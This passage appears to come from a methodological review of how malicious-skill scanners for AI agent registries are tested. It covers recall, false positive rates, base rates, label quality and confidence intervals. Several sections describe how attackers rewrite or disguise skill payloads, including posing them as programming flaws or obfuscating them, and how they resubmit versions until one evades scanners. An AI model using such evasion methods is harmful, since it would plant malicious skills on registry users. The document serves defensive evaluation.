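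The SkillSentry results seem to have the same problem. On the set with structural rewriting, the published percentages imply 50 harmful and 50 harmless skills, but the percentages for Cisco's scanner with a language model imply verdicts on only 45 of the harmful skills and 46 of the harmless ones. For example, its recall of 75.56% is 34 out of 45. Counting the missing verdicts as passes would give a recall of 68% and an FPR of 18%, while counting them as blocks would give 78% and 26%.

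### Are the harmless packages rewritten too?

A test set can include harmless packages without testing how a scanner treats rewritten ones. In the SkillSentry experiments, five of the seven existing scanner configurations have exactly the same false positive rate on the structural set as on the packed set. For example, Cisco's scanner with a language model has a rate of 19.57% on both. Two very different kinds of rewriting are unlikely to cause the same number of false alarms in each of five configurations, so Li and colleagues probably used the same unrewritten harmless skills in both sets.

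If so, the FPRs for the packed set were measured on ordinary skills and don't show how often the scanners would flag harmless packed ones. Ji and colleagues found that packing harmless skills raised the FPR of Cisco's scanner from 2% to 30%, which suggests that the difference is large. SkillSentry flagged nine of 50 harmless skills (18%) in the structural set and four of 50 (8%) in the packed set. If both sets used the same harmless skills, the gap reflects variation between runs, not a difference between kinds of rewriting.

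Once a tester has an FPR for ordinary packages (f₀) and one for rewritten packages (f₁), the rate that a registry should expect depends on the share s of its harmless packages that come in the rewritten form:

FPR = (1 − s) × f₀ + s × f₁.

In the PyPI study, GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged 4.8% of ordinary packages and 62.5% of obfuscated ones. If one harmless package in 20 were obfuscated, the overall false-positive rate would be about 7.7%. A weighted average makes sense here because honest developers don't choose the form of their code to get past a scanner.

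### Averages and worst cases

Attackers choose the form of their code, so an average over kinds of rewriting overstates how well a scanner protects against them. SkillSentry's recall averaged 93.59% on the four rewritten sets, but it was 76% on payloads disguised as programming flaws, which is the disguise an attacker who knew the results would choose. A report should give the recall and false positive rate for each kind of rewriting, and then the lowest recall.

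A stricter figure counts a harmful package as caught only if the scanner flags it in every form:

worst-case recall = (number of packages flagged under every kind of rewriting) / (number of packages).

Suppose a scanner misses 10% of malicious packages under each of four kinds of rewriting. Its worst-case recall, the share of packages it catches under all four, is 90% if it misses the same packages each time and 60% if the missed packages never overlap. The four separate recall figures would be 90% in both cases.

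Combining several kinds of rewriting can also have a larger effect than using one alone. In Honarvar and colleagues' puzzles, the agents succeeded at least 88.5% of the time when the researchers added one kind of useless code (loops, conditions, functions or comments), but 64.0% of the time when they added all four. Renaming everything as well lowered this to 55.7%. The researchers arranged the versions as a family tree, with each version one step away from its parent, so they could measure the effect of each step. Solving a puzzle is a different task from judging a package, but a scanner test could use the same arrangement.

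Averages can also combine scores from different scanners. SkillSentry's abstract compares its average F1 of 92.95% on the rewritten sets with 80.07% for "the strongest baselines", but no scanner scored 80.07%. Li and colleagues got that number by averaging the best baseline F1 on each of the four sets. Cisco's scanner with a language model had the best score on three sets, and skillspector's rules had the best on the fourth. The table compares this composite with what each scanner achieved on all four sets.

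| | Average recall | Average FPR | Average F1 | Lowest recall | Highest FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillSentry | 93.6% | 8.2% | 93.0% | 76% | 18% |
| Composite of the best scanner on each set | 86.0% | 31.7% | 80.1% | 70% | 80% |
| Cisco, language model | 68.0% | 18.7% | 71.2% | 28% | 28% |
| skillspector, rules | 31.0% | 39.7% | 25.9% | 0% | 80% |

A registry could match the composite only if its operators knew which attack was coming. Of the composite's 31.73% FPR, 20 points come from skillspector's 80% FPR on the VulMask-style set. Compared with Cisco's scanner, the best single alternative, SkillSentry's F1 is 22 points higher, rather than the 13 the abstract suggests, and its FPR is about 11 points lower, rather than 24.

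The paper averages its results on ordinary skills in the same way, reporting 96.26% for SkillSentry and 93.79% for the best baseline on each benchmark. These averages don't show that skill-vetter in OpenClaw did slightly better than SkillSentry on MalSkillBench, with an F1 of 97.44% against 96.43%.

### Opposite results for the same attack

Two studies can also get different results for the same scanner and the same kind of attack. Ji and colleagues report that Cisco's scanner caught 84.7% of skills rewritten with VulMask, which makes a payload look like a programming flaw. Li and colleagues report that it caught none of their "VulMask-style" skills with either its default rules or data-flow analysis, and 28% with a language model.

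The two tests used different skills. Ji and colleagues rewrote 150 synthetic attacks from a benchmark called SkillJect, while Li and colleagues' percentages imply that they used 50 harmful skills. The two groups probably also implemented the rewriting differently. In Ji and colleagues' test, rewriting gave the scanner more to flag. Its recall on the synthetic attacks rose from 64.0% to 84.7%, and its number of findings on a separate sample of real malicious skills rose from 27 to 47. In Li and colleagues' set, the scanner's rules matched nothing, harmful or harmless.

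The two teams may also have used different versions or settings. Ji and colleagues call their configuration static, although its token use suggests that it may have included a language model. Including one would not explain the gap, because Li and colleagues' version with a language model still missed 72% of the attacks.

Neither figure is good evidence of whether the scanner recognises a disguised payload. Ji and colleagues give no FPR for harmless skills rewritten with VulMask, so the scanner might have flagged those just as often. In Li and colleagues' test, the four configurations that flagged nothing had flagged between 7% and 32% of the harmless skills in the other sets. The harmless skills in this test may have been easier, or something may have gone wrong in the scans. Adding a few harmful skills that each scanner normally catches would show whether the scans were working. To settle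 the disagreement, someone would have to run one version of the scanner, with one blocking rule, on both sets of files.

### How good are the labels?

Recall depends on which packages the tester counts as harmful. Yang and colleagues reviewed 157 skills that Liu and colleagues had labelled malicious and confirmed only 95. They also reviewed 193 from Guo and colleagues' collection and confirmed 148. Of all 350, they confirmed 243 (69%), judged 53 harmless, and found the other 54 risky or unclear.

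Wrong labels make indiscriminate scanners look better. Of the 157 skills originally labeled harmful, only 95 were confirmed. Against the original labels, a scanner that flagged exactly those 95 would have a recall of 60.5%, while one that flagged everything would have 100%.

The registries removed all 157 skills after Liu and colleagues reported them, and the researchers treat the removals as independent confirmation of their labels, in addition to the sandbox runs and manual review. The removals are fairly weak support, because a registry may remove a risky skill as a precaution without deciding that its author meant harm. Yang and colleagues' labels are also one team's judgement. The two teams disagree partly because their definitions differ. Both look for intent, but Liu and colleagues infer it from suspicious behaviour and the way the code carries it out, while Yang and colleagues rate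 intent and harm separately. A study could report its results under both sets of labels to show how much its conclusions depend on the choice.

Yang and colleagues left the 54 unclear skills out of their test because the scanners have no category for them. This makes the measurements cleaner but the test easier than a registry's task, which includes deciding about such skills. They did keep the 34 skills from the first collection that they had reclassified, using them as harmless controls. These look much like attacks, and scanners had trouble with this set. Tencent's scanner had an F1 of 0.16 on it with DeepSeek-V4 and 0.79 with Qwen3.6.

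Yang and colleagues' abstract gives the number of skills as 1,147, but the rows of their dataset table add up to 1,477 (886 malicious and 591 harmless). The results for each scanner also add up to 1,477, so 1,147 is almost certainly a typo.

### New attacks and new sources

Researchers should test a trained scanner on kinds of rewriting that were absent from its training. Montaruli and colleagues used the same six transformations to train and test their classifier. A stricter design would train on five and test on the sixth, leaving out each transformation in turn. Researchers should also fix the scanner's threshold before they see any test results. Huang and colleagues did this for SkillScreen. With thresholds set for 99% recall, it caught 98.7% to 99.1% of malicious skills in the test.

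A test should hold out harmless packages as well as attacks, because the harmless packages may change too. Huang and colleagues tested SkillScreen on unseen attack families and, separately, on skills from three unseen sources. They also tested two other trained classifiers and GPT-5.5 with a prompt.

| Detector | Recall, new attack families | FPR, new attack families | Recall, new sources | FPR, new sources |
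|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillScreen | 95.6% | 3.3% | 97.3% | 36.0% |
| ModernBERT-large, a trained text classifier | 96.0% | 4.1% | 94.1% | 54.8% |
| Word-frequency classifier | 94.6% | 8.9% | 95.6% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.5, prompted | 72.1% | 0.7% | 42.8% | 0.9% |

The trained detectors kept their recall on new sources but flagged far more harmless skills. GPT-5.5 raised few false alarms but missed more attacks. When Huang and colleagues set SkillScreen's threshold to catch 99% of malicious skills, it wrongly flagged 22.6% of harmless skills with new attack families and 50.5% with new sources.

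The 36% FPR came from the choice of harmless skills. In the validation set used to choose the high-recall thresholds, 165 of the 169 harmless skills came from one collection, while the harmless test skills came from two others. One contains 90 skills built on a template that malicious skills share, and SkillScreen flagged all of them. The other contains 455 skills that describe security tools, and SkillScreen flagged 17% to 30% of these, depending on the training run. The template skills account for nearly half of the false positives. Real registries don't consist of skills from one template, so the 36% probably overstates the FPR on a registry. But registries do publish security tools, so the false positives on the 455 are a realistic problem.

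Attack collections can be just as uneven. Guo and colleagues found that VirusTotal's recall changed by up to 66.3 percentage points depending on which part of MalSkillBench they used. VirusTotal ranked at the top on the skills from public sources, which one campaign dominates, but near the bottom on the whole benchmark. Overall recall on the public skills would mostly measure whether a scanner can detect that campaign.

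### How many alarms are real?

How far precision falls in a real registry depends on the base rate, the share of packages there that are harmful. If the base rate is π, then

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × FPR).

Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, a base rate of 0.16%, or about one in 627. Take two of the better results in Yang and colleagues' comparison, both with the model Qwen3.6. Cisco's scanner had a recall of 95.1% and an FPR of 17.8%. On Liu and colleagues' collection it would raise

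- 157 × 0.951 ≈ 149 correct alarms
- 98,223 × 0.178 ≈ 17,484 false alarms.

About one alarm in 118 would be correct. The skill-vetter checklist, with 93.0% recall and a 6.3% FPR, would raise about 146 correct alarms and 6,188 false ones, or about one correct alarm in 43. The two-point difference in recall hardly matters here, while the difference in FPR determines the reviewers' workload.

The count of 157 is a lower bound, because Liu and colleagues never ran the 94,093 skills that their first filter did not select. Some attacks may also have stayed hidden in the skills they did run. But a stricter definition could lower the count. If we count the 95 skills that Yang and colleagues confirmed, about one in 195 alarms from Cisco's scanner would be correct, and one in 71 from skill-vetter.

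Other collections have much higher base rates. Guo and colleagues cite a count of 76 malicious skills among 3,984 on ClawHub. *Technical Report* (2026) describes a scan that confirmed 76, but warns that this was not the total because the researchers did not have time to review every flagged skill by hand. It also counts copies of the same skill separately if they have different names or authors. The share was even higher during the ClawHavoc campaign.

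| Population | Base rate | Precision, Cisco with Qwen3.6 | Precision, skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced test set | 50% | 84.2% | 93.7% |
| ClawHub, mid-February 2026 (824 of about 10,700) | 7.7% | 30.8% | 55.2% |
| ClawHub, earlier count (76 of 3,984) | 1.9% | 9.4% | 22.3% |
| Two registries, January 2026 (157 of 98,380) | 0.16% | 0.85% | 2.3% |

These figures hold only if recall and FPR stay the same across populations, which the SkillScreen results make doubtful. They are still a better guide for a registry than precision on a balanced set.

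A scanner with low precision can still be useful for deciding which skills a person should review. A registry that receives 500 new skills a day would have to review about 89 false alarms a day from Cisco's scanner or 32 from skill-vetter, which is possible with enough staff. Automatically blocking that many harmless skills would be much harder to justify. Huang and colleagues present SkillScreen as a filter for human review. At an FPR of about 21%, they calculate a precision of 34% if one skill in ten is malicious and 4.5% if one in a hundred is.

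### How much could be luck?

Small test sets leave a lot of room for chance. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true values that are reasonably compatible with the result. If a scanner flags a share p of n packages, one standard formula (Wilson's) for the interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

SkillSentry caught 76% of the VulMask-style attacks, apparently 38 of 50, with an interval of about 63% to 86%. It raised no false alarms on that set's 50 harmless skills, but a scanner with a true FPR of 5.8% would do the same about one time in 20. At the base rate in Liu and colleagues' collection, a scanner with that FPR and 76% recall would be right in about one alarm in 49. Having no false alarms on 50 skills therefore can't show that a scanner would be precise in a registry. To be similarly confident that the FPR is below 0.1%, a tester would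 need to see no false alarms on about 3,000 harmless packages.

The formula assumes that the packages are independent, but attackers' copies are not. Yang and colleagues removed duplicates from the 703 skills that Guo and colleagues had collected, and 193 remained. Liu and colleagues attribute 85 of their 157 skills (54.1%) to one attacker. A scanner that catches one copy will probably catch the others, so 85 copies may provide little more information than one. The tester should keep one copy of each attack, or calculate the interval by resampling whole families of attacks instead of single packages.

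Resampling also works for measures that have no simple formula. Huang and colleagues drew 2,000 random samples with replacement from their test skills and recalculated SkillScreen's FPR at 99% recall for each. The average was 22.6%, and the interval ran from 13.5% to 37.0%. The interval is this wide because the threshold depends on about 15 of the 1,500 malicious skills in the test, the ones with the lowest scores.

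Every detector was tested on the same samples, so the differences between detectors can have intervals too. On new attack families, ModernBERT-large's false positive rate at 99% recall was 7.8 points higher than SkillScreen's, but the interval for the difference ran from −3.4 to 22.1, so the two may be equally good. On new sources, the difference was 24.1 points, with an interval from 14.4 to 32.7, so chance in the choice of test skills is unlikely to explain it. These intervals don't account for how the results would change on yet another source, and the test on new sources suggests that this could matter more than sampling.

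### Attackers who adapt

A test with a fixed list of rewrites gives the attacker one try at each. A real attacker may see the verdict and submit another version. If a scanner had a 95% chance of catching each version, independently of the others, it would catch all ten of ten versions only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Versions of the same package are not independent, so the true figure could be much higher, or lower if the attacker learns from each verdict. A test can measure this by reporting the share of harmful packages for which no working version has passed after one, five and twenty tries.

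That figure means little unless the report also states what the attacker could see. An attacker who learns only "blocked" or "published" has less to work with than one who receives a list of findings or can run the scanner privately and repeatedly. Private runs are realistic for most skill scanners because their code is public. Results from an attacker who adapted to one scanner also shouldn't be treated as results for another, as in the tests that tuned their rewriting against Cisco's scanner and then compared that scanner with a sandbox.

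Defenders can adapt too, and a test should then measure their false alarms as carefully as their detections. Kaiser and Dhar (2026) found in *PRETEXT* that a detector that kept learning lowered the attacker's success rate but reached a false positive rate of up to 62%. A registry that updates its scanner after each missed attack could detect a rise in false alarms by keeping a fixed set of harmless packages out of the updates and rescanning it after each one. The set should include ordinary packages, rewritten ones and legitimate security tools, since scanners have wrongly flagged all three.
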